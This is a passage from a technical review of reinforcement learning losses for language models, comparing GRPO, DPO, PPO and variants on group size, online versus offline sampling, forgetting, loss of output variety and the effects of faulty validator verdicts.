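*It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, not the RLAC team; October 2025, revised January 2026) argues that a group is useful mainly because it provides passing and failing outputs to compare, and much less because it gives an accurate baseline. If so, two outputs per prompt should be enough. When one passes and the other fails, they receive advantages of +1 and −1.

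Reducing the group to two outputs does change how much each prompt counts. For a prompt with a true pass rate of *p*, a passing output has a failing partner with probability 1 − *p*, so its average advantage is 1 − *p*, and a failing output's is −*p*. The average weight on the bracketed difference is therefore *p*(1 − *p*), compared with about √(*p*(1 − *p*)) in large groups. With groups of two, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 gets 19 per cent of the weight of a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5, compared with 44 per cent in large groups.

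Wu, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on two sets of about 7,500 mathematics problems. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on one of the sets. They tested the models on MATH-500, AMC 2023, Minerva Math, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, with 32 attempts per problem. Training with two outputs per prompt achieved 98.1 per cent of the average performance of training with sixteen, and used 12.5 per cent of the outputs and 21 per cent of the training time. For the larger Qwen model on the MATH problems, training took 2.4 hours instead of 9.3.

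The figure of 98.1 per cent slightly overstates the benefit of training with two outputs, because the models could already solve some problems before training. Averaged over the five training runs of each kind, accuracy per attempt was 22.4 per cent before training, 38.3 with two outputs and 39.4 with sixteen. Two outputs brought about 94 per cent of the improvement with an eighth of the sampling. The two settings also differed in more than group size. To keep 512 outputs in every batch, the two-output runs used eight times as many prompts per batch. This meant fewer updates, so the researchers raised the learning rate eightfold to compensate.

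In shorter comparisons on geometry problems with images and on programming, training with two outputs per prompt again gave similar results to training with sixteen, in less time. In a longer mathematics run, two outputs performed better than sixteen when pairs that had both passed or both failed were replaced with new samples.

The case for small groups is weakest on prompts that the generator rarely solves. Wu, Ma and colleagues answer that small groups lose nothing if the total number of outputs stays fixed, and the arithmetic supports them. At a pass rate of 0.05, a group of sixteen outputs has a 56 per cent chance of containing both a pass and a fail, and eight separate pairs have a 55 per cent chance that at least one pair does. The generator may also improve between one pair and the next.

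But their main experiment did not hold the total number of outputs fixed. Both settings went through the problems ten times, so each problem received 20 outputs with groups of two and 160 with groups of sixteen. If a problem's pass rate stayed at 0.01, the chance of at least one pass would be 18 per cent with 20 outputs and 80 per cent with 160. A single pass would also count for less in a group of two, where its advantage is 1, than in a group of sixteen, where it is 3.87.

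The results offer weak evidence of this drawback. The distilled model solved 46.8 per cent of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 32 attempts after training with two outputs, compared with 56.4 per cent after training with sixteen. But AIME has only 30 problems, and the larger Qwen model showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction after training on the same data.

Bay and Yearick calculate how many outputs a group needs before its average update reaches 95 per cent of the large-group value. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 needs 11, and one with a pass rate of 0.05 needs 69. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, they estimate that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be unanimous. The required group sizes depend on the uncertain assumption that GRPO's large-group weighting is the right target, but the share of unanimous groups does not.

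None of the runs in *It Takes Two* used DPO. Two-output GRPO gives every pair of one pass and one fail the same weight, whatever its margin, and its loss compares the generator with the copy that generated the outputs instead of with a reference model. The experiments are good evidence that GRPO can work with few outputs per prompt, but they don't test whether DPO could replace it. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, DPO scored 7.5 points lower than GRPO.

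### Two meanings of "the same"

Wu, Ma and colleagues call a loss contrastive if its gradient is a weighted sum over preferred outputs minus a weighted sum over dispreferred ones, with almost any weights allowed. DPO fits with one output on each side, and GRPO fits with however many passes and fails are in the group. BCO, the classification loss from the previous section, fits too. The definition covers so many losses that knowing a loss is contrastive is little help in predicting how training will go.

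Gaikwad's *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* uses a stricter test, counting two objectives as the same only if a fixed set of algebraic rearrangements reduces them to one formula. Objectives that pass are guaranteed to rank outputs identically. One condition is that the weight on a pair may depend on the prompt but not on which two outputs are in the pair or what else is in the group.

GRPO fails this condition. For example, if output *a* has a reward of 1.0 and output *b* has a reward of 0.6, their advantages in a group of two are +1 and −1, a gap of 2. Adding two outputs with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 shrinks that gap to about 0.9, although *a* and *b* are unchanged.

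These rewards are not verdicts, but the argument also applies to verdicts. In GRPO, the gap in advantage between a pass and a fail is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 2 in a group of two and 3.02 in a group with one pass in eight. DPO has no such dependence on the group, because its loss on a pair depends only on the log-ratios of the pair's two members. DPO's gradient weight does vary with the margin, but Gaikwad's test compares objectives, not gradients, and allows the logistic curve that causes this variation as part of the formula.

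Both papers can therefore be right. GRPO and DPO belong to the same broad family of losses that favour passes over fails, but neither formula can be rearranged into the other. Gaikwad cites *It Takes Two* as consistent with the proof.

However, the proof depends on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which the variant Dr. GRPO leaves out. Bay and Yearick show that Dr. GRPO's weight on the bracketed difference is *p*(1 − *p*). Spread over all the pass–fail pairs, that is 1/*K*² for each one, or 1/64 in a group of eight, whatever the other outputs are. Without the division, the gap between *a* and *b* in Gaikwad's example would be 0.4 in both groups, so the example would no longer separate GRPO from DPO. Xiong and colleagues also found that the division made little difference to accuracy, so the dependence on the margin looks like the more important distinction.

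### Giving GRPO a weight that depends on separation

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) argues that GRPO should not weight all the pairs in a group equally. Its method, ConSPO, gives each output a score *s*, the average log-probability of its tokens. It then compares every pass with all the fails in the group:

$$P \;=\; \frac{\exp(s_{\text{pass}}/\tau)}{\exp(s_{\text{pass}}/\tau) + \sum_{\text{fails}} \exp(s_{\text{fail}}/\tau)}$$

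Training raises log *P*. The gradient on a pass's score is proportional to 1 − *P*, so it is large when that score is close to the fails' scores and shrinks as it rises above them. Training pushes down higher-scoring fails more strongly. If the group has one pass and one fail, 1 − *P* equals σ(−(*s*<sub>pass</sub> − *s*<sub>fail</sub>)/τ). This is DPO's weighting with average log-probabilities in place of log-ratios, much as in SimPO.

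The figures below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | ConSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40.0 | 39.0 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.1 | 55.3 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.1 | 49.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 30.3 | 31.9 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.2 | not tested | 63.0 |

ConSPO leads in every row, by 2.4 to 4.4 points over GRPO. On the smallest model it also beat the best of six other recent variants, which scored 42.8. The table gives each method's best result from evaluations run every 100 updates, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

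It is less clear that the new weighting explains the lead. The experiments set τ to 10, and average log-probabilities per token differ by only a fraction of that. If the tokens in two failed solutions have typical probabilities of 0.74 and 0.45, the solutions score about −0.3 and −0.8, and the more likely one gets a push only 5 per cent larger (a factor of *e*<sup>0.05</sup>). With weights this close to equal, *P* depends mainly on how many fails the group contains. In a group of eight, the total push is about 0.88 with one pass and 0.5 with seven passes, while GRPO gives 0.33 in both cases. ConSPO may therefore help mostly by giving more weight to hard prompts.

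The paper's ablations don't settle this. Returning to GRPO's simple difference between passes and fails, while keeping ConSPO's scores, lowered the smallest model's average from 44.4 to 42.7. That change removed the emphasis on both hard prompts and hard pairs. The result was still 2.7 points above GRPO, compared with 4.4 for full ConSPO, so part of the gain comes from scoring outputs by log-probability instead of by GRPO's clipped ratios. Lower values of τ, which would make separation matter more, gave worse results.

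Truong and colleagues put extra weight on hard pairs within DPO. They multiply the loss on a pair by (1 − *q*)², where *q* is the probability of the correct order under the generator's implied rewards. In their agent experiment, this raised accuracy on Bamboogle from 76.0 to 81.6 per cent and on AIME 2024 from 43.3 to 50.0 per cent, a gain of two problems out of 30. But they report a β of 0.001. If that value applies to this loss, a margin would have to reach about 1,100 before DPO's ordinary weight halved, so easy and hard pairs may have received almost the same weight here too.

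Li and colleagues leave the weights equal and change the generator's prompt during training. When the software computes the probability of a passing solution, it adds the group's failed solutions to the prompt, and for a failed solution it adds the passing ones. At test time the prompt contains only the problem. The training change raised the mathematics test scores of two models of about four billion parameters by 0.3 to 1.9 points.

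### Clipping, length and the reference model

Simplified versions of DPO and GRPO both update the generator using the difference between a pass and a fail. Three parts of the full versions make their updates differ further.

GRPO clips each token separately. Wu, Ma and colleagues set the limits at a 28 per cent rise in probability for tokens in passing outputs and a 20 per cent fall for tokens in failing ones. If only one side of a pair has reached its limit, the update acts only on the other side. DPO doesn't limit individual tokens, but its weight shrinks as the margin between the two whole outputs grows. This restrains updates on long outputs much more tightly than clipping does. If every token in two 200-token outputs moved to GRPO's limits, the margin would be about 94, and at β = 0.1 DPO's weight would fall to roughly a six-thousandth of its starting value.

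Standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each output, while DPO adds up their log-probabilities, so the two updates are not quite in the same direction when the outputs differ in length. If a pass has 200 tokens and a fail has 1,000, DPO gives every token in both outputs the same weight, but GRPO gives each token of the fail only a fifth of the weight of a token in the pass. GRPO therefore does less to discourage each step of a long wrong solution. The equation at the start of this section still holds for standard GRPO if each gradient is first divided by its output's length.

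GRPO can run without a reference model, as in Olmo 3, but DPO cannot. If developers keep GRPO's KL penalty, it acts on every prompt, including those whose responses all receive the same verdict.

It also gives GRPO a finite target. Mroueh solves for the best generator in each round, assuming a frozen reference model, no clipping and exact optimisation. The margin between a pass and a fail is

$$m \;=\; \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

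where *p* is the pass rate of the previous round's generator. With β = 0.1, this is 20 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 33 at 0.1, compared with 10 at every pass rate for plain verdicts, without division by the standard deviation.

The target changes between rounds because *p* does. With β = 1 and a reference model that passes 10 per cent of the time, Mroueh's formula gives pass rates of 76, 53 and 45 per cent in the first three rounds, after which the rate stays at about 45 per cent. The earlier calculation, with plain verdicts and the same β, gave 23 per cent, and DPO with repeatable verdicts has no finite target.

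## Whether fresh samples matter more than the choice of loss

Most comparisons of DPO with GRPO change both the loss and the age of the samples, so either could explain a difference in accuracy. GRPO usually trains on outputs that the generator has just written, while DPO often trains on a stored set. Lanchantin and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by running DPO offline, semi-online and online, and comparing it with GRPO, which they ran only online.

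### From offline to online in steps

All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same learning rate. For the mathematics runs, the researchers used about 260,000 NuminaMath problems and tested each model by sampling 50 solutions per problem. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard error in brackets.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
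| None | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| DPO, new samples every 100 updates | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| DPO, new samples every 10 updates | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on Math500. Synchronising the sampling copy of the generator every 100 updates raised the gain to 11.5 points, and synchronising after every update did not raise it further. The ranking of the last four runs changes from test to test, and the differences between them are mostly within the standard errors. Those errors include only the variation between sampled solutions, not between training runs.

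In the mathematics runs, semi-online and online DPO also refreshed the reference model, while offline DPO kept it frozen. Repeated refreshes weaken the restraint on the generator, so they may account for part of the five-point gap. Freezing the reference model in the online runs would have made the comparison fairer, but a frozen reference model made collapse into very short outputs more likely.

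The chat runs are a cleaner test because every DPO run kept the reference model frozen. Their prompts were 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and a reward model replaced the validator. AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4, measures the model's win rate against a fixed opponent, adjusted for length. Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o, is a similar test with harder prompts, and its 95 per cent intervals extend about two points either way.

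| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 (1.3) | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 (1.5) | 38.2 |
| DPO, new samples every 10 updates | 81.6 (1.0) | 43.0 |
| DPO, new samples every 5 updates | 78.7 (1.2) | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 (1.0) | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 (1.2) | 54.3 |

Moving DPO from offline to online added 30 points on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard. Switching from online DPO to GRPO lowered the AlpacaEval score by 8 points and raised the Arena-Hard score by 4, so the choice of loss mattered less and neither loss was consistently better. The evidence that semi-online training nearly matches online training is weaker for chat than for mathematics. Syncing the generator every ten updates lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7 points, and syncing it every 100 made training too unstable to use. 100 updates would have gone through the whole set of 1,000 prompts about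 three times.

Other teams have found larger differences between losses on fresh samples. DPO did much worse than GRPO in Xiong and colleagues' mathematics experiment, and worse than a version of GRPO when Truong and colleagues trained an agent. Neither comparison isolates the loss, but both give reason to doubt that the tie extends to every model, or to agents that work over many steps. The loss can also matter on stored outputs, where Future Policy Approximation did better than DPO.

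### Keeping the runs stable

Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge suddenly. They reduced how often this happened by raising epsilon, a small constant in Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes. Adam divides each change by the recent size of the gradient, so when the gradient is close to zero, it can magnify noise into a full-sized step. A larger epsilon in the divisor prevents this but slows learning, which a higher learning rate can offset. They used an epsilon of 10<sup>−4</sup> for mathematics, ten thousand times the value in the main chat runs. DPO may be especially prone to this problem because its gradient shrinks as the margins grow.

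Averaging GRPO's loss over the tokens of each output made training less stable, so the researchers left the averaging out.

Outputs gradually became longer in the stable mathematics runs. They also became longer in the semi-online and online chat runs, but largely because the reward model gave long answers higher scores. The researchers didn't correct the reward for length during training, but they used a length-adjusted reward score to choose the final version of each model.

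### Earlier comparisons of DPO with PPO

Early comparisons of DPO and reinforcement learning varied both the loss and the age of the samples. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on five preference datasets. DPO trained the generator directly on the stored pairs, while PPO used the same pairs to train a reward model that scored new outputs from the generator.

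PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher on programming and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. The choice of dataset mattered far more, with DPO's average ranging from 54.7 to 61.0. Because PPO trained on fresh outputs and DPO did not, the experiment does not show how much of the 0.7-point difference came from the loss.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of DPO that drew new samples from the model between rounds. On a safety dataset, offline DPO produced safe responses 71.8 per cent of the time when it started from a model already trained to imitate safe answers. With new samples, the rate rose to 86.7 per cent after one round and 99.7 per cent after two, about the same as PPO. Cleaner labels probably helped too, since removing ambiguous pairs from the original data had raised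 offline DPO to 95.8 per cent. The resampled version remained well behind PPO in helpfulness.

Resampling did not fix DPO's poor results on programming, where tests supplied nearly perfect verdicts. The table shows results for Code Llama 34B. For APPS, a collection of programming problems, it gives the percentage of introductory problems that the model solved within five attempts. On CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten of them for the hidden tests.

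| Training | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.6 | 15.2 |
| Offline DPO | not tested | 0.0 |
| DPO with resampling | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 22.4 |

This is the strongest result against the view that sample age explains everything, but the samples in the DPO runs were not very fresh. For APPS, Xu and colleagues drew only five programs per problem. When all five failed, they used a solution from the dataset as the preferred output, which the generator might almost never have written itself. The offline run on CodeContests used only programs from the dataset, and the trained model wrote many meaningless fragments.

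PPO also needed careful tuning. In its basic form, it reduced the APPS score from 38.6 to 18.0. The final result depended on normalising the advantages, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model towards the generator. The choice of loss therefore mattered here, but so did settings unrelated to it.

### Why old samples lose their value

A stored pair records an error that the generator made when it wrote the output. Suppose that half of the generator's solutions to a problem are correct, 40 per cent contain a sign error and 10 per cent misread the question. On average, four in five pairs then train the generator against the sign error. If training reduces sign errors to 2 per cent of solutions and the other two shares grow in proportion, about 82 per cent of solutions are correct and 16 per cent misread the question. Misreading now causes about nine in ten failures,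 but four in five stored pairs still concern the sign error.

New samples would focus training on the misreading. They would also reveal errors that the generator developed after the stored pairs were collected, such as stopping before the final answer.

The set of useful prompts also changes during training. A prompt that is too hard to yield a pair at the start may yield one later, once training on other problems has raised its pass rate, but an offline run never samples it again. It also keeps using pairs from problems the generator now nearly always gets right.

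DPO can still compute its loss on old outputs, even if the model learns little from them. In reinforcement learning, old outputs also violate the assumption that outputs come from the current model. PPO corrects for this with the ratio between current and earlier token probabilities. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the proof behind this correction relies on a separate advantage for each token, whereas GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. They therefore ran GRPO only on outputs from the latest model.

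### The theory of coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a mathematical account of what stored data can miss. Their central idea is coverage, which measures how well the source of the data represents what a trained generator might write. If the pairs come from the reference model, the coverage constant is the largest value of this ratio over all prompts and outputs:

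$$C \;=\; \max_{x,\,y}\;\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A large *C* means that some generator could often write outputs that hardly ever appear in the data. Let ε be the average squared error of the learned rewards on the reference model's outputs. Song and colleagues prove that the trained generator falls short of the best possible one by at most an amount proportional to

$$C\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

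Offline DPO requires *C* to hold for every possible generator. Online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and bounded rewards requires it only for generators within a limited KL divergence of the reference model, because the penalty rules out the rest.

Their counterexample shows how DPO can fail without full coverage. The reference model writes outputs A and B equally often and never writes C. DPO learns rewards for A and B that are each only 0.01 too low. With β = 0.1, each output then has *e*<sup>−0.1</sup>, or 90.5 per cent, of its ideal probability, and the remaining 9.5 per cent goes to C. No pair contains C, so the loss does not penalise this. Online training would sample C, and the KL penalty would be infinite.

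A real language model gives almost every output some probability, so the infinite penalty is an idealisation. The bound for online training is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the theorem allows a KL divergence of up to 20. A generator that always wrote one output with a reference probability of two in a billion would be within that limit, even though it would be about 500 million times more likely to write that output than the reference model. The theorem explains why offline DPO is more exposed to missing data, but it cannot predict the size of the gap in a real run.

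The theory also suggests a remedy that needs no new verdicts, HyPO (Hybrid Preference Optimization), which trains on stored pairs with DPO and estimates the KL penalty from fresh, unlabelled outputs. Song and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5 per cent against reference summaries, compared with 44.4 per cent for DPO, and its KL divergence from the reference model was 49, compared with 69. Part of the benefit of fresh samples can therefore come just from keeping the generator close to the reference model. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO.

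DPO does not always go wrong when outputs are missing from its data. An example adapted from theirs has three outputs with equal reference probabilities, which the model represents by the number pairs (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The data contain only one preference, for the second output over the third. Training fits this preference by giving the first number in each pair more weight than the second. A moderate shift changes the three probabilities from one third each to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The preferred output has become less likely, and most of the probability is now on the first output, which is not in the data. The model has generalised correctly if that output is the best one, but if it is a bad one, only a fresh sample would reveal the mistake.

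Kang proves a result that favours stored data. Under the assumptions described earlier, including a single best output with a clear lead, the expected gap between the best output and the one the learned reward ranks highest shrinks exponentially with the number of stored comparisons, so each tenfold reduction takes about the same number of extra comparisons. But this result is about identifying the best output, and a generator has to write it, which can be much harder.

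### The same data in a different order

Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because the order of the samples also matters. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training with the same loss, IPO, on four sets of human preferences. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for the true preferences, and most of the generators had 770 million parameters. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally produced better outputs.

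The researchers then saved every pair from the online runs and trained new models on them. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduced the online result. Shuffling them removed most of the advantage of online training on all but one dataset. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits the finding that DPO on mathematics can go 100 updates without new samples.

Offline training hardly improved on the starting model even when both outputs in each pair came from the final, strongest online model. It worked better when at least one output came from the starting model. A pair seems to be most useful when the generator could plausibly have written its outputs at that stage of training.

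This experiment also found that the online models wrote better outputs than the offline models, even though they ordered fewer of the stored pairs correctly (about half, compared with 60 to 70 per cent).

The benefit of fresh samples depended partly on the loss, since some losses tolerate old samples better than others. Tang and colleagues repeated the test with a loss that only imitates the preferred output. Online training still tended to perform better, but shuffled online data worked about as well as data in the original order. Larger generators also narrowed the gap between shuffled and online training on two of three tasks.

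### Why sampling can help without new information

Fresh samples help in the experiments on human preferences, which is puzzling because the reward model that labels them was learned from the stored pairs, so its labels add no information to those pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that online and offline training should reach the same generator if optimisation is exact and the reward model and the generator can express the same set of rewards.

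Swamy and colleagues used offline and online DPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts, keeping the loss and settings the same. For online training, they sampled 25 summaries per post and paired the ones that the reward model ranked first and last. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they reduced the amount of preference data.

Online training did better even though both versions used the same form of regularisation, which is evidence that weak regularisation does not fully explain the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the advantage did not seem to come from the number of samples.

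The researchers' preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A model can learn a simple judge from limited data, and online training then searches only for generators that suit this judge. With offline DPO, the model has to learn the harder task directly. If so, online training's advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this with two-word summaries, where online training gained about one point, and separately with a score that counts words shared with a particular human summary, where it gained nothing.

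Fresh samples have a more straightforward advantage when there is a validator. Math-Verify or a program test gives a verdict on each new output, so sampling adds information that the stored pairs lack. Tang and colleagues likewise distinguish learned preferences from settings with access to the true reward. The theoretical equivalence between online and offline training is therefore a weaker argument against resampling in self-critique training than in training on human preferences.

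### The cost of resampling

Frequent resampling slows training because updates have to wait for generation. Suppose the longest output in each batch takes 100 seconds to generate and each update takes 20. An online run that alternates between generation and updates needs 12,000 seconds for 100 updates. With enough machines, a semi-online run could generate all 100 batches at once in 100 seconds. The updates would take another 2,000, for a total of 2,100 seconds.

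Both runs generate the same number of outputs, but the semi-online run spends less time waiting because it uses many more machines at once. With a fixed number of machines, the saving is smaller and comes from letting a machine that has finished a short output start on a later batch instead of waiting for the longest output to finish. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this advantage but do not measure it. They used 32 GPUs for updates and eight for generation in their single-task runs.

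Overlapping generation with updates should save the most time on long reasoning and agent tasks, where one attempt can take far longer than an update. DPO can allow this overlap, but Olmo 3's version of GRPO did too.

DPO uses less memory than GRPO because each update processes two outputs per prompt instead of the whole group, though it still has to generate the group to find a pass and a fail. Very frequent resampling may not be necessary. DPO-VP drew new samples only six times and achieved most of the improvement of several reinforcement learning systems. For mathematics, a sensible approach is to start with a long interval between rounds of sampling and shorten it only if accuracy drops.

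### Forgetting

Fresh samples protect only the skills that the prompts exercise. Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to train models on mathematics, on chat, and on both. This time they used GPT-4o as the judge for AlpacaEval, so the figures differ from those above.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
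| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Training on chat after mathematics erased the model's improvement on Math500 and left it 14 points below its starting score. In the opposite order, the model's chat ability improved. Some of this difference may come from β, which was 0.01 in the chat stage and 0.1 in the mathematics stage, so the chat stage restrained the generator less. Mixing chat and mathematics prompts in every batch largely avoided the problem.

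Fresh outputs can reduce side effects if training uses them to measure how far the generator has moved from its starting point, as HyPO does. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat data and evaluated it on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Offline DPO lowered its score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. HyPO also had a slightly higher win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval, so limiting the generator's movement did not remove the benefit of the preference data.

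### Loss of variety

Online training can raise accuracy while making the generator's outputs more alike. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the next token, fell sharply under both DPO and GRPO. Entropy did not fall in the offline run, but the researchers measured it on outputs from the sampling copy, which never changes in an offline run, so this is not evidence that offline training preserves variety. They also tried rewarding entropy directly, at four strengths, but could not reliably keep it stable.

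Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, explain how fresh groups can crowd out rare solutions. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the outputs pass, and that a fraction τ pass by using an unusual method. With *K* samples, the probability that the group contains both passes and fails but no example of the unusual method is

$$(1-\tau)^K - (p-\tau)^K - (1-p)^K$$

If the pass rate is *p* = 0.5 and the chance of sampling an unusual correct method is τ = 0.05, the probability that a group produces an update without containing that method is 45 per cent for two samples, 66 per cent for eight and 19 per cent for 32. Pairs often produce no update, because both outputs pass or both fail. Groups of 32 usually contain the unusual method. Groups of eight nearly always produce an update but often don't contain the unusual method. The update then tends to move probability towards the common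 solutions, so the pass rate can rise while the unusual method disappears.

The experiments showed the same pattern. On AIME 2025, GRPO with groups of eight was more accurate on single attempts than GRPO with groups of two, but it solved fewer problems within 256 attempts. This complicates the earlier case for two-output groups, since their advantage may appear only with many attempts per problem.

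F-GRPO reduces the loss of variety by giving less weight to prompts that the generator often solves. It multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup>, where *p* is now the share of passes in that group. With γ = 1, a group with one pass in eight keeps 0.875 of its weight, and a group with seven passes keeps 0.125. For Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, this weighting raised the average share of mathematics problems solved within 256 attempts from 64.1 to 70.3 per cent, without reducing single-attempt accuracy or requiring extra sampling.

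Fresh sampling alone will not preserve a method that the generator uses once in a hundred attempts, because most new groups will not contain it. Storing rare passes from earlier rounds, as V-STaR did with all its solutions, might keep them in the training data, but the generator would then train partly on older samples.

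## What wrong verdicts and weak critics do to each method

Most of the comparisons so far assume that the verdicts are correct, but real validators make mistakes. A false pass is a verdict of 1 for a wrong output, and a false fail is a verdict of 0 for a correct one. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong outputs that pass, and the false-fail rate is the share of correct outputs that fail.

The more common error depends on the validator. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty validators in reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a rule-based answer checker failed 10.4 per cent of right answers, most of them harmless variants of the expected form, and passed no wrong ones. A language model acting as validator failed 16.2 per cent of right answers and passed 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. Program tests also tend to give false passes, because they cover too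 few inputs. In RLAC, a critic that misses a fault causes a false pass even if the validator never errs.

### Random errors and the policy gradient

Suppose that errors strike at random, with fixed rates *f*<sub>pass</sub> and *f*<sub>fail</sub>. A right output then receives an average verdict of 1 − *f*<sub>fail</sub> and a wrong one an average of *f*<sub>pass</sub>. The difference between them is

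$$D \;=\; 1 - f_{\text{pass}} - f_{\text{fail}}$$

With perfect verdicts, *D* is 1. A policy gradient without normalisation depends on the verdicts only through the difference *D*, because a baseline subtracts any reward that all outputs share. Error rates of 0.1 each reduce *D* to 0.8, which shrinks the average update to 80 per cent of its size without changing its direction.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in an idealised model of GRPO, the generator improves if *D* is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. In the paper's training runs on Python problems, the change between improving and getting worse also came at *D* = 0.

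GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the observed verdicts. If the true pass rate is 0.2 and both error rates are 0.1, the observed pass rate is 0.26, and the standard deviation rises from 0.40 to 0.44. The gap in advantage between right and wrong outputs falls from 2.5 to about 1.8 (0.8/0.44), or 73 per cent of its original size.

GRPO's normalisation doesn't exactly cancel the shrinkage that random flips cause. Each verdict is still 0 or 1, so the standard deviation doesn't shrink along with the signal. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, argues that the cancellation is exact because rescaling all the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, but random flips rescale only the average reward.

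Hou measured how wrong verdicts affected a one-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics. With 10 per cent of verdicts flipped, the model kept 91 and 106 per cent of its gain in two runs. With 30 per cent flipped, it kept 61 and 83 per cent on a separate validation set. When the validator checked only the format of the answer, the model kept 30 and 16 per cent.

False passes seem to do more harm than false fails. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO under each kind of error. Its average accuracy over six benchmarks was 48.4 per cent with clean verdicts, 47.8 with a 10 per cent false-fail rate and 46.8 with a 10 per cent false-pass rate. One likely reason is that wrong outputs outnumber right ones on hard prompts, so equal error rates produce more false passes than false fails. If the true pass rate is 0.2 and both error rates are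 10 per cent, a hundred outputs contain about eight false passes and two false fails.

Some of the evidence that training tolerates wrong verdicts is weaker than it looks. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 with rewards inverted on 40 per cent of questions, against 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards inverted on 30 per cent. In another experiment, entirely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. That model can reconstruct more than half of the test's questions from their first 60 per cent, so the gain may come from answers it had already memorised.

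### Random errors and preference pairs

For pairs, verdict errors affect both the pool of passing outputs and the pool of failing ones. If both error rates are 0.1 for the prompt with a true pass rate of 0.2, then out of 100 outputs, 18 right ones and 8 wrong ones pass, while 2 right ones and 72 wrong ones fail. The preferred output is therefore right with probability 18/26, or 0.692, and the dispreferred one is wrong with probability 72/74, or 0.973.

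Multiplying the two gives 67 per cent of pairs in the correct order. Only 0.8 per cent are reversed, because a reversal needs a false pass and a false fail in the same pair. The other 32 per cent join two outputs of equal true quality, nearly always two wrong ones. The mix changes with the difficulty of the prompt:

| True pass rate | Correct order | Reversed | Both wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
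| 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% | 84% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 0.8% | 30% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 49% |

On the hardest prompts, most pairs train the generator to prefer one wrong answer to another. If the verdict errors are random, the updates from these pairs cancel on average and add only noise, but this takes many fresh pairs. Offline training reuses a fixed set of pairs, so it repeats the same arbitrary preferences, and DPO treats them as certain.

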